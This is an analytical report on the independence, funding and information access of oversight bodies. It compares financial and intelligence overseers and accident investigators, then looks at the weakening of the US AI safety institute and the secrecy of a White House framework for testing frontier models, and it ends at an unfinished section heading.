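The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, then refused to ask for more money. In November 2025 the bureau told a court that it would run out of money early in 2026 and could not legally draw more from the Federal Reserve (Cooley's *CFPB Faces Uncertain Future as Funding Shortfall Looms*). It relied on a Justice Department opinion about the law, which says that the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "earnings". The department took "earnings" to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses.

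At the end of December, a judge ruled that the Trump administration must keep requesting money for the CFPB (Texas Bankers Association, *Court rules that Trump Administration must fund CFPB*, 2026). The bureau asked for $145 million in January and received it, but its leaders were cutting pay and benefits and still wanted to lay off nearly all staff (Government Executive, *CFPB staves off furloughs after receiving funding*, 2026). Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026) reports that three judges had ruled against the attempt to halt funding by late September. One of these rulings came from Oregon, and by then the administration had suspended the policy (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

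The CFPB still had money in the autumn of 2026, and its agreement with the staff union had postponed mass layoffs. The administration's last plan would have left about 550 posts, less than a third of the number when Trump took office, and cut enforcement staff by 80%. These figures come from *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*, by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for a stronger bureau. Judges can order a director to request money and keep employees, but it is much harder for them to make a director who dislikes the bureau investigate a bank vigorously.

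Independent income therefore protected the bureau's existence better than its work. The original design might have done more, because Congress had protected both the funding and the director who requested it. Once the director lost that protection, a hostile president could use the director to attack the funding.

### A British watchdog in the Cabinet Office

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. Parliament created it in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. Its nine members come from both chambers and several parties. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. But the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, employs the committee's staff and controls its budget, even though the committee's job includes examining parts of the Cabinet Office.

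The members have sometimes been independent. In July 2020 the government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to become chair. The committee instead elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with the help of opposition members, and the party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group. About a week later the committee published a critical report on Russian interference in British politics. The previous committee had sent the report to the prime minister in October 2019, but he had not cleared it before the December election.

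The committee's funding problem developed more slowly. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, complained that its resources had not grown since 2013, although spending on the intelligence agencies had risen by billions of pounds. He warned that the committee might be unable to keep working without an increase, and wanted its staff moved out of the Cabinet Office. Officials with many other demands on their budget had little reason to pay for more scrutiny of themselves, even if the government wasn't hostile to the committee.

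The committee's leaders wanted to do the job but had too little money, while the consumer bureau had money but a leader who wanted to close it. Neither money nor willing leadership made up for the lack of the other.

### Do allies save an agency?

Protected posts and secure funding both need someone to defend them. *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compared four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s or 1990s.

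| Agency | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Regulated airline routes and fares | Abolished |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Regulated railways and road haulage | Abolished |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Advised Congress on science and technology | Abolished |
| National Endowment for the Arts | Gives grants to artists and arts organisations | Survived |

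Shockley argues that a strong "policy network" made the difference. Such a network consists of connected organisations and institutions that depend on an agency or care about its work, and can quickly produce political support when it is in danger.

The Office of Technology Assessment was well protected in other respects. No president could dismiss its director, and its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from Congress. But its main customers were congressional committees. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they wanted to show they could cut Congress's own spending, and a small office that few voters had heard of was an easy target. It had defenders in both parties, but not enough. The arts endowment, by contrast, had given money to museums, orchestras and theatres all over the country, which had a strong reason to call their representatives.

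Four cases are too few to prove the theory. Congress had already decided to deregulate airlines, railways and haulage, so two of the agencies were losing their purpose. Their weak networks may have been a result of that loss rather than the reason they closed. Knowing that an agency survived also makes it easier to see its network as strong. The arts endowment did survive, but Congress cut its budget by about 40% for 1996 and stopped most of its grants to individual artists.

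Allies can sometimes get a closed body reopened. The same Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on fair and efficient procedures. Lawyers and judges kept arguing for it, including Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who seldom agreed on other matters, and it reopened in 2010. The Office of Technology Assessment has had supporters too, but Congress has never reopened it.

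An oversight body has a harder time recruiting allies than the arts endowment did because it has no grants to give. Its work benefits the public, but Olson's logic suggests that the public will rarely organise to defend it. The organisations with the most at stake are often the ones it oversees, and relying on their support would make capture more likely.

The consumer bureau's allies had narrower interests. The union that defended it in court represents employees who would have lost their jobs, and the states that brought the Oregon case use the bureau's help to protect their residents. These groups could sue because they stood to lose something specific, and the court orders they won kept the bureau open. Civil liberties groups can criticise the empty seats on the privacy board, but they can't ask a judge to make the president nominate anyone.

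An overseer's allies can also attract opponents to it. Most of the consumer bureau's political supporters are Democrats, which helps the bureau when Democrats hold power but makes it a more attractive target when they don't. A body with fewer but more varied supporters may be safer.

### The cost of insulation

The more firmly a law protects an official, the less voters can do about a bad one. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, is a good example. Gorsuch writes in his opinion that Humphrey was a former congressman with close connections to the timber industry, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him because his conservative views were an obstacle to the New Deal. The Supreme Court later ruled the dismissal unlawful, though Humphrey had died by then. If the timber industry really had captured him, for-cause protection would probably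 still have kept him in office, since sharing an industry's outlook is not neglect or malfeasance.

Insulating overseers from politics can also make their mistakes last longer. No politician can dismiss the surveillance court's judges, and for years they renewed approval for the bulk collection of telephone records, based on a reading of the law that an appeals court eventually rejected. An elected committee can make the same mistake, as the intelligence committees did, but voters can replace its members.

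The democratic objection to insulating an auditor or a privacy board is weaker than the objection to insulating a regulator like the FTC. A protected regulator that gets a rule wrong can cost companies and their customers a lot of money before anyone corrects it. A body that only investigates and reports can't force anyone to act on its mistakes, and other people can challenge its findings if they can see the evidence. The objection to insulating such a body is stronger when the evidence is secret.

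A body that seems impossible to influence may also provoke attempts to abolish it. The Second Bank of the United States had 25 directors, and the president could appoint and remove only five of them. President Andrew Jackson distrusted a bank he could not control. In 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter, then easily won re-election. Once the charter expired, the country had no central bank for about eighty years.

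## What keeps an overseer informed and able to speak?

Overseers with secure jobs and enough money still have to find out what an agency is doing and tell somebody who can act on it. Even the surveillance court's well-protected judges have depended on the government to report its own violations. Canada, Norway and Australia gave their intelligence overseers more power to investigate for themselves. In the United States, the board that investigates transport accidents has an unusual right to a written answer to its recommendations.

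### Who may open which files

In the 1970s, officers in the security branch of Canada's national police burned down a barn, opened mail, and stole the membership list of a legal separatist party. After a royal commission investigated, Parliament moved the branch's work to a new civilian agency in 1984, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), and created the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC) to watch it. The Interim Committee of Parliamentarians on National Security reported that CSIS could not withhold information from SIRC "on any grounds", except for Cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' private deliberations.

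The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency replaced SIRC in July 2019. Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) gives it a right to information held by any federal department, including confidential legal advice. The agency decides whether a document is relevant to its work, so officials can't lawfully refuse a request by calling the document irrelevant. It still has no right to see cabinet confidences.

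Norway's secret services illegally spied on the political left, particularly in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the State Administration Database. In 1995, while a commission was still investigating, Norway's parliament created the seven-member EOS Committee to oversee them. The committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) reprints the law, which lets members demand access to archives, premises and installations of all kinds. A service that objects can record a protest, which the committee must publish, but it still has to comply. Members also search the services' computer systems themselves, and the committee's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) notes that the services don't learn what the members searched for.

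Australia's intelligence watchdog grew out of a smaller embarrassment. In November 1983, masked and armed trainees from the country's foreign spy agency stormed a Melbourne hotel in an exercise, without warning the hotel or the police. A royal commission was already examining the intelligence agencies, and it recommended an independent watchdog. The governing Labor Party had made a similar suggestion to the commission, while the opposition had "real reservations", according to Dreyfus, a Labor politician and former Attorney-General. Parliament created the post of Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) in 1986. IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) describes direct access to the agencies' premises and systems, and a power to take sworn evidence during formal inquiries.

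| Overseer | Strongest right | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SIRC (Canada, 1984–2019) | See everything CSIS held, apart from Cabinet confidences | Could not follow a case into other agencies |
| Review agency (Canada, since 2019) | See any department's files and decide what is relevant | Cabinet confidences |
| Parliamentary committee (Norway) | Enter premises and search systems | Ministries' internal documents and the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive information |
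| Inspector-General (Australia) | Enter premises, search systems and compel sworn evidence | Most of the work of four agencies, until June 2026 |

### When officials resist

Norway's law gives its intelligence overseers a broad right to see information and doesn't mention the exception for the most sensitive intelligence. Parliament added that exception by a separate decision in 1999, to protect the identities of secret sources, information from foreign partners, and people with roles in resisting a possible occupation. In 2013 the overseers asked parliament whether the exception still applied. Parliament upheld it in 2017 without changing the law's wording, so anyone who reads only the law will overestimate what the overseers can see. The overseers receive regular updates on how much material the exception covers, and they can see that material once it becomes less sensitive.

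In Canada, the dispute between the intelligence review agency, NSIRA, and the departments it reviews is about delay as well as secrecy. NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes "institutional resistance" to its access rights, inconsistent answers to its requests, and old computer systems that made documents hard to find. Several departments improved that year. The agency complained to senior officials, and sometimes to ministers, with "mixed results". *6 years on, Canada's intelligence watchdog says it still struggles* (Malone, 2025) reported the same problem in December 2025. The agency has considered telling the public about delays as they happen, because a legal right to a document is much less useful if the document arrives after the review is over.

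Canada's overseers had a separate dispute over Cabinet confidences when they investigated Chinese interference in elections. In June 2024 a minister told Parliament that the law gave them no right to Cabinet papers, but that the prime minister had "exceptionally" allowed some disclosure (openparliament.ca (2024)). They saw these papers only because the head of the government they were examining agreed. SIRC had faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Interim Committee of Parliamentarians on National Security mentions an arrangement in which a minister relayed Cabinet's instructions to CSIS, presumably in a form that SIRC could read.

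In Australia, the longest dispute was over which agencies the Inspector-General could examine. An independent review in 2017 recommended adding four, including the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs. A second review in 2019 recommended adding only two, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 20*. A bill to add all four lapsed before the 2025 election, and its successor took effect only in June 2026. For most of those nine years, the Inspector-General had full access to six agencies and almost none to the others.

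Within those six, disputes seem to be rare. IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes a "high degree of cooperation" and breaches that were mostly minor and easily corrected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because secrecy prevents the office from publishing its full inquiry reports.

### Who may cut the text

Overseers of secret agencies can rarely publish everything they find, so it matters who decides what to remove. No minister or official has editorial control over the Canadian review agency's findings, though the agency must leave out information that would damage national security. The prime minister must put its annual report before Parliament within 15 sitting days. A similar deadline in Britain would have prevented the long delay to the parliamentary committee's report on Russia. The Canadian agency can also send Parliament a special report when it thinks the public interest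 requires one. It sent the first in 2024, on the handling of intelligence about Chinese political interference.

Norway's overseers send each service the passages that concern it before publication. The service can point out factual errors, and the overseers must accept its decisions about which information is classified. The service can't delete criticism just because it disagrees, but its control over classification lets it remove the facts that would make the criticism persuasive.

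A service can also ask the overseers to print its reply. In their report for 2025, the overseers examined court rulings on secret methods such as phone-tapping and hidden cameras in terrorism and spying cases. They found that 91% of the police security service's requests came from preventive work, where the police need less evidence than in a criminal investigation. Parliament allowed the methods in preventive work in 2005, but expected the police to use them there only rarely. In its reply, printed as an appendix, the service argued that the threats had changed. It also cited the overseers' earlier restraint in its defence, pointing out that they had reported the growing use of these methods for years "without expressing criticism".

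Norway's EOS Committee can't order a service to stop. In 2014 it criticised the police security service for collecting airline passengers' data without legal authority. When the service continued, the committee reported this to parliament in its *Special report to the Storting on PST’s unlawful collection and storage*. The committee can also tell parliament that it should read classified material, as it did in the case of Frode Berg, a retired border inspector whom Russia arrested in 2017 for spying for Norway. According to newsinenglish.no, members of a special parliamentary committee could read the EOS Committee's report on the case only after parliament demanded it, and Berg and his lawyer could not read it at all.

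SIRC's history shows why publication matters. A civil liberties group complained that CSIS had spied on opponents of an oil pipeline. SIRC could read everything CSIS held on the matter, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *AGC Appeal Factum* (2024). But it investigated in private and dismissed the complaint, so the group could not judge whether the dismissal was right.

In another case, SIRC's published report for 2014–15 revealed that CSIS was keeping data about people who posed no threat, which it had collected under warrants. The judges who had issued the warrants learned of the programme from SIRC's work. In 2016 a judge ruled that CSIS had been keeping the data illegally for ten years. The judges were in much the same position as the American surveillance court, except that another overseer could inspect the agency and publish what it found.

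### An answer within 90 days

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended changes to the door. The aviation regulator made an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering all the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

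The safety board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator. A law signed in January 1975 made the board fully independent. It also gave the transport secretary 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for adoption or reasons for refusal. The answers are public.

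The secretary can still reject a recommendation but must answer it. If a similar accident happens later, journalists and victims' families can look up who rejected the advice and why. Private companies have no such duty, although the safety board publishes the recommendations it sends them and tracks the results.

The safety board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone. But a minor change to a manual counts the same as an expensive new safety system, and a body can raise its score by asking only for what people will accept. The figure also doesn't show how long adoption takes. The safety board began recommending automatic systems to stop trains from colliding around 1970. Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing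 them in 2020.

Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has a weaker version of this system. It says departments respond to its recommendations and provide plans for carrying them out, and it tracks their progress. Its reports in 2024 contained 45 recommendations, but departments varied in how quickly and fully they replied.

### Working with the companies under investigation

The safety board has only about 400 staff and can't employ an expert on every aircraft, ship and train, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join an investigation as "parties". Their engineers help collect and check the facts under the direction of a board investigator. The aviation regulator takes part in every aviation investigation.

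Several rules limit what the companies gain from this. They can't send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and they can't release information from the investigation without permission. They may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

The board has enforced these rules against large companies. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation for publishing information about a fatal crash in California. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the board's information from another investigation, after Boeing shared details with reporters.

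The system still carries a risk of capture. In the late 1990s, the research organisation RAND studied it at the board's request and warned that parties facing huge lawsuits had a strong reason to steer an investigation away from themselves. Courts can't use the board's final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which reduces this incentive, but a finding of fault can still hurt a company's sales and reputation. A company may also know more about its own product than anyone at the board does.

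### What lawyers can miss

Rights of access are less useful if nobody on the overseer's staff understands what they are looking at. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing could not find any record of its factory staff removing and refitting the panel. The safety board's engineers examined the panel in a laboratory and found none of the damage that its four retaining bolts would have caused if they had been in place. The engineers concluded that the bolts were already missing when the panel moved, which a lawyer could not have learned even by obtaining every relevant document.

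Norway had a less dramatic example involving software. The law lets its foreign intelligence service store metadata about messages that cross the border by cable, such as who sent them and when, for up to 18 months. The service can store the content only for specific targets and with a court's permission. The law defines metadata as data that describes other data, which leaves it unclear whether an email's subject line is metadata or content.

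The service stored email subject lines in bulk as metadata, even though a subject line can reveal what a message is about. It had bought software based on technical standards for email, which place the subject line with the addresses rather than in the body of the message. In 2016, an expert group led by the computer scientist Olav Lysne had advised that subject lines should count as content, but the government's proposal for the law didn't mention this advice.

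Lysne later became one of Norway's seven intelligence overseers. According to the EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025), the overseers asked the service on 20 December 2024 how its system applied the legal definition. In January the service noticed the subject lines and disabled the software module that stored them. In April it found two more modules with the same kind of data. It didn't fully stop the storage until around the start of September, and it deleted the whole dataset later that month.

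The service stressed that it had found the problem through its own checks and had never used the subject lines for intelligence. Both statements may be true, but it found the problem within weeks of the overseers' question, which may well have prompted the search. The overseers criticised the service for breaking the law and for taking too little care to avoid doing so. Nobody knows how many subject lines it stored, because it deleted them without recording the number.

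At the end of 2023 Norway's overseers had 26 staff, including 13 in a legal unit and seven in a technological one. They have their own access cards and workstations at the intelligence service. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has had more trouble checking what departments tell it. In one review during the pandemic, it could not carry out its planned verification at all twelve departments, so it relied on documents and meetings with the departments' own experts. Officials who choose the documents and then explain them can mislead a reviewer without lying.

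Australia's Inspector-General has also depended on technical help from the agencies it reviews. In October 2022 iTnews reported a plan to improve inspectors' computing skills so that they would not need that help. Recruiting is hard because security clearances take a long time and other employers want the same people. The office had 49 permanent staff in June 2025, fewer than it had planned, and a year later it had to start overseeing four more agencies.

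### Did scandal strengthen Canada's overseers?

Canada replaced SIRC with a body that had wider powers, which seems to support the ratchet theory, in which each scandal leaves oversight stronger. The most important scandal began in 2002, when American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, at a New York airport and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. In 2006 a public inquiry found that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him. It recommended a system of review that could follow information from one agency to another, which SIRC had no power to do.

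Parliament didn't create such a body for another 13 years, and oversight weakened in the meantime. CSIS originally had a second overseer, an inspector general who reported to the minister, but the government abolished that post in 2012 and gave its work to SIRC. SIRC's own chair had resigned in 2011 after newspapers reported on his business dealings.

A dispute over new powers, not the Arar case, created the political opportunity. In 2015 a Conservative government let CSIS disrupt suspected threats as well as collect information about them. Critics complained that oversight had not kept up, and the Liberals won that year's election after promising to strengthen it. The 2019 law requires the review agency to examine at least one aspect of CSIS's disruption work every year.

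Much of the design for Canada's 2019 oversight reform came from the Arar inquiry, but it took a change of government to get the votes to pass it. This fits a pattern in which scandals strengthen oversight slowly and unreliably. Reformers may have to wait years for a chance to act on a scandal's lessons, and an overseer can lose powers in the meantime. Canada's overseers can now see more than they could in 1984, but they also have much more to watch, including the new powers to carry out cyberattacks abroad that the 2019 law gave the country's electronic spy agency.

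### Do strong powers make a body last?

Norway's committee has existed for about 30 years, Australia's Inspector-General for 40 and the American safety board for almost 60. Strong powers may have helped them survive, but political support for oversight could explain both the powers and the survival, since politicians who want strong oversight will probably also keep funding it. Australian Labor had wanted an intelligence watchdog before it created one, and Norway's parliament chose to give its committee sweeping rights.

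Norway's overseers spent 40.8 million kroner in 2023 and 52.3 million in 2025, an increase of 28%. This could mean that their powers bring them support, or that parliament wanted more scrutiny of the cable surveillance that began in late 2023.

Comparisons within one country show more clearly what legal powers can do by themselves. Every Canadian department is subject to the same access law, but some cooperate much better than others. Norway's parliament restricted its overseers' access without amending the statute, and the overseers had to accept it. In both countries, access varied with the attitudes of officials and politicians even though the law was the same.

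Strong investigative powers don't protect an overseer's members from dismissal. By law, a president can dismiss members of the US National Transportation Safety Board only for cause, but the White House dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a public reason. The board kept its right to investigate and to demand answers from the transport secretary. A president could leave those powers intact and still get milder reports by filling the board with friendly members.

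The powers to access information and publish findings probably improve an overseer's work more than its chances of survival. They may also help it survive indirectly, by making decline easier to see. Politicians can ignore an overseer's public warnings, but they can't easily claim they didn't know. For example, Canada's review agency told the public that departments were resisting it, and Australia's Inspector-General reported being short of staff.

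### The price of publicity

An agency may become less frank if it expects its admissions to be published. Australian agencies reported 42 possible breaches to the Inspector-General in 2024–25. If each had led to hostile press coverage, the agencies might have begun interpreting "breach" more narrowly. Norway's intelligence service briefed its overseers for months about a data storage problem and then became the subject of a special report to parliament. Its managers might reasonably wait longer before raising the next problem, even though they have a legal duty to cooperate.

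An overseer can protect the people who give it information and still publish its conclusions. In Norway, officials must testify, but prosecutors can't use this testimony against them without their consent, and the overseers can't name civil servants unless the ministry agrees. In the United States, the safety board can publish relevant parts of the transcript of a cockpit recording, but not the audio. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty.

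Keeping a report secret doesn't guarantee that it's frank either. The director of CSIS sends the minister an annual report on its operations, with a copy to the review agency. An appendix to the 2023–24 report listed 22 breaches of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to CFJC Today, the review agency found that the list gave too little detail for the minister to judge how serious the breaches were, and that CSIS might have broken the law by not reporting them properly.

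## Are AI safety institutes weakening in the same way?

The British and American AI safety institutes are only three years old, but their records already look very different. The US institute still tests frontier models, but during 2026 it lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and some of its independence from the White House. The UK institute has kept its funding and staff, and still speaks publicly. Its main weakness, a lack of legal powers, dates from its creation.

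### An alarm without a scandal

The alarm began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then the British government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models, and the taskforce became the UK institute in November 2023. President Biden signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), at almost the same time. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute, which became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

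Both institutes count as crisis-driven because a sudden alarm led to their creation. But no investigation had come first, unlike in 1976, when the Church Committee's findings had made a strong case for a permanent overseer with subpoena power. Most of the harms people feared in 2023 had not happened, and AI companies had themselves helped to raise the alarm. The companies offered to let governments test their models, and both governments accepted without passing a law to back up the arrangement.

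### New names in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It also kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced AI, one of the main worries of 2023, so its work changed less than the new name suggested.

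The US institute's future looked less secure. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The government then left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Axios had learned in late May of a plan to use the name in that headline, and a draft announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. A few days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

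Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony on 27 May that he wanted a place that could tell people whether someone had checked a model, but that he didn't want the government to regulate AI (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). NIST (2025) described the institute as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research, and kept it in the same agency.

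One of the institute's new duties is a poor fit for an overseer. The institute was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which meant defending the commercial interests of the companies whose models it tested. Lutnick made this change openly, so it isn't mandate drift, but it could encourage the kind of shared outlook that Wilmarth calls cognitive capture.

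The institute's third name came from President Trump. In late September 2026 he told technology executives that the government would officially rename AI "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" described it badly (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* refers to an executive order on the subject that month. The federal government had adopted the term by mid-November, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026)). The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably between Trump's speech and 8 November, when ABC News used the new name. The duties listed on its website are almost the same as in 2025, with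 "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the US institute, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to the Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration.

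The reported objection was to Anthropic in particular. If the Post's account is right, whether a candidate was acceptable as director depended partly on the president's quarrels with one of the companies the institute tests. An institute might reasonably hesitate to appoint a former employee of a company whose products it tests, but a general rule against hiring from the industry would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

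Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July. The department said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the institute's acting head (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*). He was still doing both jobs in November.

In between, the institute had what looked like a success. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward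 safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first.

Six days later, the Commerce Department's announcement had disappeared from its website. The link led to an error message and later to the institute's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department didn't explain the removal. The practical damage was probably small, because NIST had also published the announcement on its own site and the companies' agreements seem to still be in effect.

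More seriously, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

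Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a computer network could help criminals do the same before anyone repairs the weakness. That risk is a reason to leave out the dangerous details, as the UK institute does, but not to withhold every conclusion. The pause also has no clear end, because it lasts for as long as the order takes to implement.

By November, officials at the institute had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News notes that some people welcomed the idea because being closer to the president could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had ordered from his science advisers.

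The Commerce Department has also removed its ban on political interference in science. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed one of the institute's findings. Without the ban, a scientist who is asked to soften a result has one less rule to cite. And while the reports stay secret, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials later claim.

### What the June 2026 order asks for

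On 2 June, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Most of it concerns cyber defence. The part on frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified set of tests for how well AI models can hack and a voluntary system for letting the government see the strongest models early.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is good enough at hacking to be a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model before any public release.

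None of this is compulsory. The order says explicitly that it doesn't authorise a licensing or approval requirement for new models. Biden's 2023 order went further by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

The order doesn't mention the US institute. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, through the commerce secretary, but the director has no other role. The institute says on its website that it leads "unclassified evaluations", so the most sensitive testing of cyber skills now happens elsewhere. This could work well, since the NSA knows more about hacking than anyone at NIST and can use secret intelligence. But the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign computer systems, so it may value a model's ability to hack. It also has little tradition of publishing what it learns.

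Independent reviews of the order found other weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

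### A framework few people can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but still declined to publish it (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

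The little that is known about the policy comes mostly from leaks. Three people familiar with it said it would cover the top models from American developers and exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The best open models were less capable than the best American ones at the time. But review before release matters more for open models in one respect, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

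CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and soon received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the useful text was blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

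Only the companies under review have seen the rules, so the public can't tell whether a developer has kept its side of the arrangement or whether the government treats friendly companies more leniently. The surveillance court's secret interpretation of "relevant" had a similar effect before 2013, because the people who would have objected to it didn't know about it.

### What the US institute still publishes

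The institute has not been completely silent. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported halt, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of about six months, and its hacking ability was similar to that of an Anthropic model from February, a lag of about four months. Companies and governments can use estimates like these, and few other public bodies produce them.

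The institute also still writes guidance. NIST's news page lists two items under the institute's newest name: key practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, and draft advice on measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

Public assessments of American models seem to be missing. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. After the renaming in June 2025, the US institute's best-known public assessments were of Chinese models, so the shift seems to have begun about a year before the halt. Nobody has published the terms of the halt, so it isn't clear whether officials made an exception for Chinese models or approved the GLM-5.2 report separately. Either way, the institute now publishes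 more about Chinese developers than about the five American ones that give it access.

### Eight times the money, or six?

ABC News reports that the UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the US institute's. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has "almost six times" the American funding and more than three times the staff.

The two comparisons use different figures for the US institute's budget. One uses the $10 million a year that Congress provides. The other uses Transformer's figure of $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute gave its annual budget as £66 million in 2025, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is about 8.8 times the first figure and 5.9 times the second, so both "eight times" and "almost six times" are roughly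 right, though "eight times" understates the gap.

The institute's annual budget has stayed flat while more developers have signed up, so funding per developer has fallen from $5 million to $2 million, or to $3 million with the loan. The lower figure is the better guide to how secure the funding is, because the loan will run out. Funding per developer is a crude measure, since a small developer takes less work than a large one and the institute has other duties. But models have also become harder to test. An AI agent that works for days on its own needs a much longer and more expensive test than a chatbot.

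### The UK institute's record

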